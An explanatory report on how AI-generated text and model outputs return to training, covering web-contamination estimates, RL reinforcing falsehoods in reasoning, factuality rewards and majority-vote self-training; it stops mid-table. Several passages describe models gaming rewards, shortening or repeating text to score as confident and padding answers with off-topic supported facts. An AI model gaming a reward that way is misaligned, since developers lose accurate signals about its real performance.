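# Training AI models on AI outputs, and who decides what they learn as knowledge

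## How do a model's outputs return to its training?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from text. People wrote nearly all of that text until about 2022, but language models now produce a growing share. Some of their output enters training by accident, because people publish chatbot answers on the web and AI developers collect web pages. Developers also generate some on purpose, since a model can write practice questions and worked solutions faster and more cheaply than people can. Either way, a model can learn from a statement that nobody checked. Whether it does depends on filters and the gatekeepers who set them. A filter is any rule, human or automatic, that determines which texts or outputs enter training.

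### How a language model learns

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. It is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9, and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if a document contains a wrong date, the penalty shrinks as the model gets better at predicting that date.

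Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model answers. After pre-training, a model continues text and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers give it example answers to imitate, or have people or other models compare two answers and then adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Judges can only reward what they notice, and they may miss a false date that is stated confidently.

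Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and high-scoring answers become more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the written reasoning and final answer. The score is the training signal, a general term for whatever determines which outputs training makes more or less likely. Ideally the score comes from a verifier, a filter that checks whether an output is correct, such as a software test, a proof checker or a person. Sometimes it comes from a vote among the model's own answers. A pseudo-label is an answer that training treats as correct only because the model or a vote chose it.

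Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the footbridge in a small town opened in 1931, and no source, test or person has established whether that is true. The statement is an unfounded output, though it may be true. If the bridge actually opened in 1934, the statement is also a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The distinction matters because a developer who wants to keep false statements out of training can find out whether anyone has checked a statement, but usually can't tell whether it is false.

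### The routes back

A model's outputs can return to training through the open web without anyone planning it. Programs called crawlers follow links and save the public pages they find, and developers filter these pages into training text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of text for training language models. The person who posts a chatbot's answer could check it first, and the site's owner could take it down or block crawlers. After that, only the developer's filters can keep it out of the training text, and they work on billions of pages at a time.

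Developers also use models to write training text. A model may rewrite web pages as clear explanations or as questions with answers, or it may write passages from scratch; both count as synthetic data. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of generation from collecting existing documents and from learning through tools, where a model runs code or calls a service and records the result. A developer can check a rewritten page against the original, and can run code to see whether it fails. A passage that a model wrote from its weights alone allows neither check, so the developer needs an outside source to check it before training.

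When a model is trained by RL on its own answers, scoring is the decisive step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts their methods partly by who validates an improvement. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal validates the changes and people audit the outcomes, and in a few no person reviews anything. Nearly all the papers fall in the second group. The survey ranks the signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of itself. It observes that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not. The footbridge's opening date is not checkable in this way, because no program can compute it.

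Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, typically a smaller "student" on the answers of a stronger "teacher". When the two models have different developers, the teacher's developer can intervene before releasing the model, and the student's developer can intervene before using the answers. The student's developer is often badly placed to catch a wrong fact, because a developer who had a reliable record of, say, bridge openings would have little need to ask the teacher about them.

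Outputs also return to training through logs. Chatbot companies keep records of conversations and can train on them where their terms allow it. If a user points out an error, the developer can discard or relabel the exchange. But people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they tend to accept a plausible wrong date. Logs of work with a built-in test are a better source. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, a model that works through a task with software tools. It writes a fix for a reported bug, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Developers later collect its successful and failed attempts and train the model to prefer the successful ones. The tests separate good attempts from bad before training starts, though they only catch the errors they check for.

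### Reading a page is not training on it

Many chatbots can search the web while answering. The software finds a few pages and copies their text into the model's input, and the model uses it to write an answer. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's weights. Tayal and colleagues make the same distinction for written feedback: a correction in the middle of a task affects only that attempt, while feedback in training changes the weights and therefore all later interactions. Test-time training is an exception, which Chen and colleagues define as updating the weights during use, in response to the current query or session.

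Retrieval and training can produce the same wrong answer about the footbridge, but the remedies differ. If the mistake came from retrieval, the owner of the travel site can correct the page, and the next chatbot that reads it will have the right year. Correcting the page doesn't change an existing model if the mistake is in its weights, so the developer has to retrain it or supply the right year some other way.

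A chatbot that reads 1931 on a web page and repeats it hasn't learned anything, but its answer may be saved in a log or posted on a new page, and then used to train a later model.

### The path of one wrong date

A writer for a travel site asks a chatbot for a paragraph about the town, and the chatbot mentions the footbridge and its date, 1931. The writer reviews the paragraph first, then an editor if the site has one. Either could phone the archive to check the date, but neither does because it is a minor detail in a paragraph about where to have lunch.

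The travel site publishes the page without blocking crawlers or requiring a login, so a crawler saves a copy. Some months later, a developer starts turning the crawl into a training set with the kind of pipeline that Yang and colleagues describe. The pipeline drops URLs on a blocklist, but the travel site isn't on it. It identifies the page as English, and the page passes the profanity checks and has enough sentences. Deduplication removes near-identical copies, which helps a little because two other sites copied the paragraph word for word. A third site had a chatbot reword it, and that version may well survive as a separate document with the same wrong year. Finally, a quality filter scores the text, and a tidy paragraph with names and dates scores well enough.

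The developer might also run an AI detector, a program that uses patterns in wording to estimate whether a model wrote a text. The detector may miss the page if the writer changed a few sentences. If it flags the page, the developer can discard it, along with many AI-written pages whose dates are correct.

So the paragraph enters pre-training, and the next model becomes slightly more likely to produce 1931 when the footbridge comes up, though one page may have little effect. Post-training could still correct the date, but only if somebody writes a question about the footbridge and looks up the answer, which almost never happens for one so obscure. No step after publication has compared the year with the archive's record.

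### How much of the web is AI text?

The amount of AI text that returns to training through the web depends on how much AI text the web contains. Estimates of its share range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they count different things.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web roughly once a month. According to the essay's methodology, the team drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran each page's text through Open Pangram, a detector that gives a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher as showing signs of AI authorship or editing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages met that threshold.

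The detector is decent for tracking trends but unreliable for judging any single page. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find. The team also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both detectors classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

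The 10% covers every page in the crawl, including those that predate ChatGPT. Among pages with a detectable publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%. Only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the July sample could enter this group, and they are not a random selection. News sites and blogs tend to run on software that writes a date into each page, while a shop's product listing or a plumber's home page often has none. The 35% could therefore be too high or too low for new pages in general, depending on whether AI text is more or less common on dated pages than on undated ones. Pew Research Center accordingly limits the claim to dated content.

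Visokay and colleagues arrive at a much higher figure for the web as a whole. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, used two detectors, and corrected for the errors of both. For August 2026 they estimate that 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, and 32.8% of pages only in English. The two studies do agree on where AI text is common:

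| Share of pages with signs of AI text | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | 29.5% | 14.6% | 6.1% | 5.8% |

The .gov figure in the first row is based on 669 pages, of which the detector flagged about five. Because the detector also flags some human writing, that figure is hard to distinguish from zero.

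Pew and Visokay and colleagues both ran Open Pangram on the same archive, but their estimates of the AI-generated share of English pages differ threefold. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting the raw share of flagged pages, which does miss some AI-generated text. The usual correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram detects 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text of a kind it had not trained on. With Pew's flagged share of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected share is (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1), or about 12.6%, so correcting for detector error alone closes little of the gap.

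The choice of pages may matter more. Visokay and colleagues count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of the pages Common Crawl captured. If Pew's sample had the same mix and none of its shorter pages contained AI text, leaving those pages out would raise its 12.6% to around 22%, still well short of 32.8%. The studies also set the detector differently. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the larger study, compared with 1% in Pew's.

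The larger study also has a weakness, because its second detector, Binoculars, did no better than chance on ordinary web pages. The estimate therefore depends heavily on Open Pangram and on assumptions about how much AI text it misses. Its margin of error for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow as a result. For English pages, the two studies support only a rough range of between a tenth and a third.

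*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, counts only new sites. The researchers sampled sites from August 2022 to May 2025 using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. They took the earliest saved copy of each page, so they did not need a date in its code. By mid-2025, their detector classed roughly 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match with Pew's 35% is partly coincidence, since the samples cover different periods and different kinds of page.

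The highest estimate comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, an agency that helps companies win search traffic, took 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that had a publication date and counted as articles or listicles, and averaged the results of three AI detectors. It found that 49.9% of new articles in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated, a share that had barely changed since early 2025. Companies mass-produce articles to attract search traffic, so it is not surprising that this figure is higher than the one for all new sites. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a news report on the estimate, cautions that many articles now mix human and machine writing, which the label "primarily" obscures.

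Even when the share of AI text among new articles levels off, the share across the whole web goes up as long as half of what arrives is AI text and the existing stock contains less. Visokay and colleagues find the overall share rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 against 4.6 in the two years before. About four-fifths of the growth since late 2021 came from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore take in less AI text than one who samples the crawl evenly, but the estimate is still 11.6% in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. All four studies use a detector from the company Pangram, so they may share its errors, although Graphite's other two detectors showed a similar trend.

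Dolezal and colleagues also tried to measure falsehood, which none of these percentages does. They had a model extract factual claims from the sampled sites and 50 people check them, then tested whether months with more AI text also had more errors. They found no significant link (a correlation of −0.19, *p* = 0.27). However, AI-written sites resembled one another more in content than other sites did, and they warn that this makes model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when successive models train on earlier models' outputs, a practical concern for pre-training. The result on errors is somewhat reassuring, but a test based on a few dozen monthly averages could easily miss a modest effect. The error rate also counted only claims that reliable evidence contradicted. If a checker found no evidence either way, as might well happen with the footbridge, they had to enter "not enough evidence",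 and the claim did not count as an error.

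## Can a model learn false facts from answers marked correct?

The footbridge's wrong date reached the training text because nobody compared it with the archive. A false statement can also get into training when a developer does check, because most RL checks only the final answer. The reasoning before the answer can run to hundreds of words and usually isn't scored. If the answer is right, training makes the whole rollout more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning.

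In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) measured how much of this false material stays in a model. Their example is a question whose correct answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both statements and answers "Mount Everest". Because the answer matches the reference, the whole rollout receives the full reward, including the false statements.

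Developers score only the final answer because doing so takes few resources and works well in mathematics and programming, where a wrong guess along the way does little harm. Atmakuru and Goyal contrast the Everest example with a model that miscounts the letter r in "raspberry", rereads the word and corrects the count. A model trying to remember where a mountain is has nothing to reread, and its wrong guesses are false claims about the world. The final answer in these examples is known to be true, but when the score comes from a vote among the model's own answers, even the answer marked correct may be false.

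### How GRPO weighs a rollout

The study used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method for training models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of rollouts, eight in this study, and a checker gives each one a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes every word of a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

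If *p* is the share of rollouts that are correct, the mean reward is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which simplifies to √((1 − *p*)/*p*). For a wrong rollout it is −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

If one of eight rollouts is right, *p* is 1/8 and the correct rollout has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. If six of the eight are right, *p* is 3/4 and each correct rollout has an advantage of √(1/3), or about 0.58. A false sentence in the lone correct rollout is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly as the same sentence would be in one of the six.

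| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Standard deviation of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update from a whole question equals the standard deviation in the last column times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest when the rollouts are evenly split between correct and wrong. So a hard question doesn't produce a larger update overall, but it concentrates the update on very few rollouts. When all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, true or false.

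The advantages in a group also add up to zero. If a falsehood appears equally often in right and wrong rollouts, the updates that make it more likely and less likely roughly cancel. But an odd claim, such as Everest being in Arizona, may appear in only one of the eight rollouts. Whether training then makes the claim more or less likely depends on whether that rollout happened to end in the right answer.

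### Tracking single falsehoods through training

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. Much of TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, was probably in the models' pre-training data, so the researchers started from the finished versions that the developers had released. QuALITY asks about 265 books and articles. For this set, they trained unfinished models on the texts, then on worked examples, and finally with RL. The models had to answer without access to the texts. A company adapting a model to its own documents might well train it in the same order. Each set supplied 3,609 questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

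To collect falsehoods, the researchers picked a correct rollout at random for each training question and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, look for a false statement in the reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini had the original story for QuALITY and web search for TriviaQA. The researchers skipped questions on which the eight rollouts were all right or all wrong, since those produce no training update. Using a model to judge facts is a weak point, but one of the researchers checked 200 of the TriviaQA falsehoods by hand and agreed with 98% of the labels.

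In a sample of 200 correct rollouts per model and question set, 27% to 55% of the reasoning sentences contained a false statement.

GPT-4.1-mini then turned each falsehood into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?", with the falsehood and three plausible alternatives as options. The researchers saved eight copies of the model at equal intervals during one pass through the training questions, and tested each copy and the starting model on the multiple-choice questions. Recall is the share of falsehoods that a copy picks. The memorization score of a falsehood is the average recall in all copies saved after it appeared, minus the recall in the last copy saved before. If a falsehood appears between the third and fourth copies, its score is the average recall in the fourth through eighth copies minus the recall in the third.

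RL can make a model more confident in general, which might raise recall of any falsehood it tends to produce. To control for this, the researchers gathered falsehoods in the same way from the 1,000 test questions, which the models never trained on.

### What the models retained

Recall of the reinforced falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, against 0.17 for the control. All six models showed the effect on both sets of questions, and the average rise was larger on QuALITY (5.66 points) than on TriviaQA (4.01). For example, Qwen3-8B picked 41.2% of its TriviaQA falsehoods before training on them and 44.9% afterwards. During a second pass through the questions, recall mostly stayed the same or rose further.

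The control is imperfect for QuALITY because recall of the control falsehoods started about six points higher than recall of the reinforced ones, which left it less room to rise. On TriviaQA, the starting levels differed by less than two points on average, and the gap in memorization scores was still 4.1 points.

The researchers also tracked falsehoods from rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, which training makes less likely, and this comparison is more convincing than either of the others. Averaged over the six models, the memorization scores for these falsehoods were about −0.2 on QuALITY and −2.0 on TriviaQA. The scores should have been positive too if producing a falsehood during training were enough to make a model memorize it, so memorization seems to depend on the sign of the reward.

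It is much less clear what a five-point rise means for someone using the model. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that a model that picks a falsehood from a list would not necessarily state it on its own. In a hand check of 200 examples, the lists never included the true answer for QuALITY, and they included it in only 39 of 200 for TriviaQA. So the score mostly measures which of several false statements a model picks, and it could change even if the model still gave the right answer when free to do so.

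On the 39 questions whose options included the truth, the model picked the true answer 27 times before one pass of training and 15 times after. It picked its earlier falsehood 8 times before and 14 times after. This is a small sample, but the falsehoods gained even though the model could have chosen the truth. The researchers also tracked the probability that a model would write the falsehood in response to the original question. That probability jumped after the falsehood was reinforced, with no comparable jump in the control. This test is closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often a user would see the false statement.

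In other checks, shuffling the options changed the scores by only 0.13 points on average, and writing new alternatives changed them by only 0.15. It is less clear whether the results hold for larger models. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far bigger and know more. The scores did not fall steadily with size among the four Qwen models, at least on TriviaQA, but that range of sizes is too narrow to say much about the largest systems.

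### Taking a statement back doesn't help

Models in the study memorized falsehoods about equally whether or not the rollout retracted them, as the Everest rollout does when the model rejects Arizona. Atmakuru and Goyal compared retracted and unretracted falsehoods from the same TriviaQA rollouts. The memorization scores differed by at most 0.18 points in any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

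In a hand check, the labels were 87% accurate for retracted claims and 91% accurate for unretracted ones. Errors at that rate would shrink a real difference by roughly a fifth, so a large one would still be visible. The result also fits how GRPO works. It gives the sentence about Arizona and the sentence that withdraws it the same positive advantage, so training makes both more likely. When the model is later asked where Everest is, it may produce the first sentence without the second.

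Training also made the models worse at rejecting the falsehoods it reinforced. When the researchers replaced one of the alternatives with "none of the above", the models chose that option 7.23 percentage points less often after training. The largest drop was on QuALITY, where the rate at which Qwen3-30B-A3B chose it fell from 41.6% to 24.0%. In the control, the average change was close to zero, although individual models moved by up to five points either way. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), RL generally makes models less inclined to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" also discourages abstaining.

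A standard safeguard, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, did little to reduce memorization. Developers use it to stop RL from changing a model more than necessary. The penalty is a deduction that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the model that RL started from. At each word, it adds up *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next words, where *p* is the current probability and *q* the original one. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a common setting, the average memorization score on QuALITY fell by only 0.52 points.

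A rough calculation shows why that is unsurprising. Suppose training raises the probability of "Arizona" at some point in the text from 1% to 5% and lowers the probabilities of the other words proportionally. The sum is about 0.041, so the deduction at that word is 0.00004, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A much larger coefficient might keep the model from learning the falsehoods, but it would probably limit useful learning too.

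The models learned these falsehoods while their test accuracy improved, so a developer who watched only accuracy would see a successful run. Over two passes, accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 8.93 points on QuALITY and 3.22 on TriviaQA. The memorization scores come from the first pass, by the end of which accuracy had risen by about 7.0 and 1.7 points. The memorization scores and accuracy gains shouldn't be subtracted from each other, because accuracy covers new questions, while memorization covers falsehoods that the researchers went looking for.

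### Why hard questions do the most harm

The memorization scores were generally highest for falsehoods from questions with few correct rollouts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If only one rollout on a hard question is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, and the same advantage applies to any false statements in it.

This is plausible, but dividing by the standard deviation can't be the only cause. The researchers repeated the main experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that estimates the expected reward differently, and got similar memorization scores overall. Dropping the division wouldn't solve the problem either. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops it, as Bay and Yearick explain, and its advantage for a correct rollout is 1 − *p*. That is 0.875 when one rollout in eight is correct and 0.25 when six are, so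 the lone correct rollout's advantage is still 3.5 times as large, compared with 4.6 times with the division.

Another possible reason is that a question is often hard because the model knows little about its subject, so the model may have few correct associations to compete with a new falsehood. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give falsehoods from hard and easy questions the same advantage and see whether the difference in memorization remains.

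### Earlier work on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that teaching a model facts it does not know can make it less accurate, even when the facts are true. They studied fine-tuning, which here means further training on example questions with correct answers. They first sorted the facts by whether a Google model, PaLM 2-S, already knew them. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across ten differently worded prompts, with 17 attempts at each.

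The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell linearly, by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts it had learned. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when the researchers stopped training at its best point and 25.8% when they continued until it had learned them all. On facts the original model had reliably known, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Either stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the damage.

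In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions chosen so that the answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. The model's answers to unfamiliar test questions then shifted towards B and C. When the unfamiliar training examples had "I don't know" as their answer, the model gave that response instead.

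RL had a similar effect. When the reward was 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong answer or abstaining, the model guessed. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. When abstaining earned 0, the model abstained more as the questions became less familiar. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which suggests that the model was overgeneralising.

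In these studies, the unfamiliar facts come from outside the model, so a developer can find and remove them before fine-tuning. In Atmakuru and Goyal's RL study, the model writes the falsehoods during training, so a developer can't remove them beforehand. These falsehoods may also be easier to learn. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned unknown facts only after many passes, whereas recall of the self-generated falsehoods rose within a single pass. This is probably because the model already found them plausible. It had just produced them, and on QuALITY it picked most of them from the list even before training on them.

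### Scoring the facts as well

If falsehoods get through because the score ignores the reasoning, one remedy is to check the reasoning too. In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), a verifier model compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages that come with the question and marks it as supported, contradicted or neutral. If a rollout has an advantage of 2, a contradicted sentence in it gets −2, so training makes that sentence less likely and the rest of the rollout more likely. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the method flips the sign for supported sentences, so the model isn't penalized for true statements that preceded a wrong answer.

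The method raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, which tests whether a model can tell true answers from false ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Both gains are relative to a model with no RL, so any RL might have produced some of the improvement. But the method also beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same questions, both on HaluEval-QA and in mathematics. These tests don't measure whether it also reduces memorization of individual falsehoods.

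The method depends on having the right passages. Li and Ng took their factual questions from datasets that come with Wikipedia text, but most questions people ask don't come with any such text. If the model wrote in passing that the footbridge opened in 1931, and no passage mentioned the bridge, the verifier would mark the sentence as neutral. The sentence would then keep the advantage of the whole rollout, so a correct final answer about something else would reinforce the date.

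Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, get around this by searching the web during training. Their method checks only the claims in the final answer, although Atmakuru and Goyal list it among methods that verify each reasoning sentence. Falsehoods in the reasoning would therefore still go unpenalized unless they also appeared in the answer. One model splits the answer, which can be several paragraphs long, into separate claims, a search engine finds evidence for each, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. With this reward, the average share of supported claims in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 45.0% to 68.1% across six tests, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts.

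Their experiments also show how easily a factuality reward goes wrong. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the reward measured only the share of claims that were supported, that share rose to 69.7%, but a judge model preferred these answers over the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Also rewarding the number of correct facts made the answers even less relevant. The researchers had to add a third component to the reward, which compared each answer with one from the original model.

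Checking facts is also expensive. The checking software originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but this took 32 high-end graphics processors, compared with 40 for the training. Human checking would be too expensive for most projects. They cite an estimate of $4 per answer, or about $64,000 for their roughly 4,000 training questions with four answers each. Checking the reasoning too would cost more, since it is often longer than the answer. A cheaper option is to prepare the facts in advance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compiles a factual checklist for each question before RL begins, though the checklist covers only the facts someone thought to include.

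More money wouldn't settle how to treat statements that the model later retracts. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that the Everest reasoning is arguably accurate as a whole, because the model withdraws every false claim in it. Many of its individual sentences are still false. A verifier like Li and Ng's lets through empty phrases such as "Wait", but it would presumably mark "Everest is in Arizona" as contradicted even if the model later withdrew the claim. Punishing such sentences might teach the model to stop trying out ideas and rejecting the bad ones, which is much of what makes reasoning useful in mathematics.

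Writing down only what it is sure of could also hurt a model's recall of facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that writing out reasoning helps models answer even simple factual questions that need no logic. Part of the benefit comes just from having more text to compute over. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think" repeated many times. Most of the benefit comes from recalling related facts, which seem to lead the model to the answer. A model that left out the facts it was unsure of might lose some of this help.

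The same study gives some reason to think that final-answer rewards can discourage false reasoning. When the related facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false. Falsehoods should therefore appear more often in rollouts that GRPO makes less likely than in those it makes more likely, which would screen some of them out. The number of false sentences in correct rollouts shows that this screening is incomplete.

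Gekhman and colleagues also simulated choosing among several finished attempts and found that favouring those with no false facts in their reasoning made the answers more accurate. A developer could use the same rule to decide which correct rollouts to reinforce, without penalising individual sentences. The developer would still have to check every fact in every rollout, and in the study this took a separate call to a model with web search for each fact.

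## Can a model improve by rewarding its own majority answer?

Atmakuru and Goyal had an answer key, so a rollout earned the reward only if its final answer was right. Developers also have many questions without known answers. They can still use RL on these by having the model answer each question many times and treating its most common answer as correct. In mathematics, this can raise accuracy almost as fast as a real answer key, at least for a while. It can also produce a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

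### A vote in place of an answer key

This method is usually called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it can train a model on the same questions it will be tested on, without their answers. The model writes many rollouts for a question, often 32 or 64, and software extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards the rollouts that agree with it, as if it came from an answer key.

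Suppose a model answers the question about the footbridge eight times. Five rollouts give 1931, two give 1934 and one gives 1928, so 1931 becomes the pseudo-label. With GRPO, each of the five gets an advantage of about 0.77 and becomes more likely. The two rollouts with the true year, 1934, each get −1.29 and become less likely.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that mathematics suits voting because its answers have a clear format, while many general tasks have no obvious way to count votes.

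### Rewarding confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident. One measure is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over all possible next words, where *p* is the probability of each word. It is 0.69 if the model gives two words 50% each, and 0.06 if it gives one 99% and the other 1%. Training can reward low average entropy. A similar measure, self-certainty, increases as the model's probabilities get further from being equal for every word. A third reward is the product of the probabilities of all the words in a rollout.

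A model can score well on these measures without answering better. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities is about 0.35 for ten words and 0.00003 for a hundred, so the shortest rollouts score highest. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with this reward, and its answers became too short. Entropy rewards led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

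Confidence rewards also seem to fail more often than votes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an entropy-based method collapsed before the end of training in 11 of 30 combinations of model and test, while TTRL collapsed in 3. Self-certainty degraded only slowly in He and colleagues' runs, though it didn't improve the model much, but it collapsed in every setting tried in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

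### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each try is right with probability 0.6. The majority of five tries is right if at least three of them are right. The chance of that is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 68%. If each try is right with probability 0.4, the chance falls to about 32%. With 33 tries, the two figures become 88% and 12%. More votes therefore make the majority more likely to be the answer the model already favors, whether or not that answer is right.

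Wang, Wang and colleagues prove more generally that as votes are added, the chance that the majority answer differs from the one the model would give most often over unlimited tries shrinks exponentially. If that answer is wrong, more votes don't help. The developer can't detect the error from the votes alone, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can often win the vote without a majority. If it comes up in 30% of rollouts and the errors are scattered over dozens of other answers, it still wins. A wrong answer wins when the model keeps making the same mistake, perhaps because of a common algebra error or because several websites in its training text had the same wrong date.

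The next update then enlarges the majority. He and colleagues start from an RL objective with a KL penalty, the deduction for moving away from the original model. If *p* is the majority answer's current share and β the penalty's coefficient, the share that maximises the objective for a fixed pseudo-label is

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). If a wrong answer has a share of 0.6 and β is 1, its share rises to 0.80. Developers normally use a much smaller β, but 1 keeps the numbers readable. If there are only two possible answers, the chance that a majority of the next five votes is right drops from 32% to about 6%. A real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. He et al. prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the initial majority answer never changes and every update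 increases its share.

They also saw this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Training can make a model's wrong majority answer displace its correct ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, the 30 questions of a 2025 American mathematics competition. The share of rollouts that agreed with the most common answer climbed towards 100%, although that answer was almost always wrong. Accuracy fell to zero, though it had started at only 0.8%.

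Their results on two larger sets of questions are more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after TTRL, on the same questions the models trained on.

| Model | AMC competition problems (83) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (1,351) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22.0 → 33.6 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
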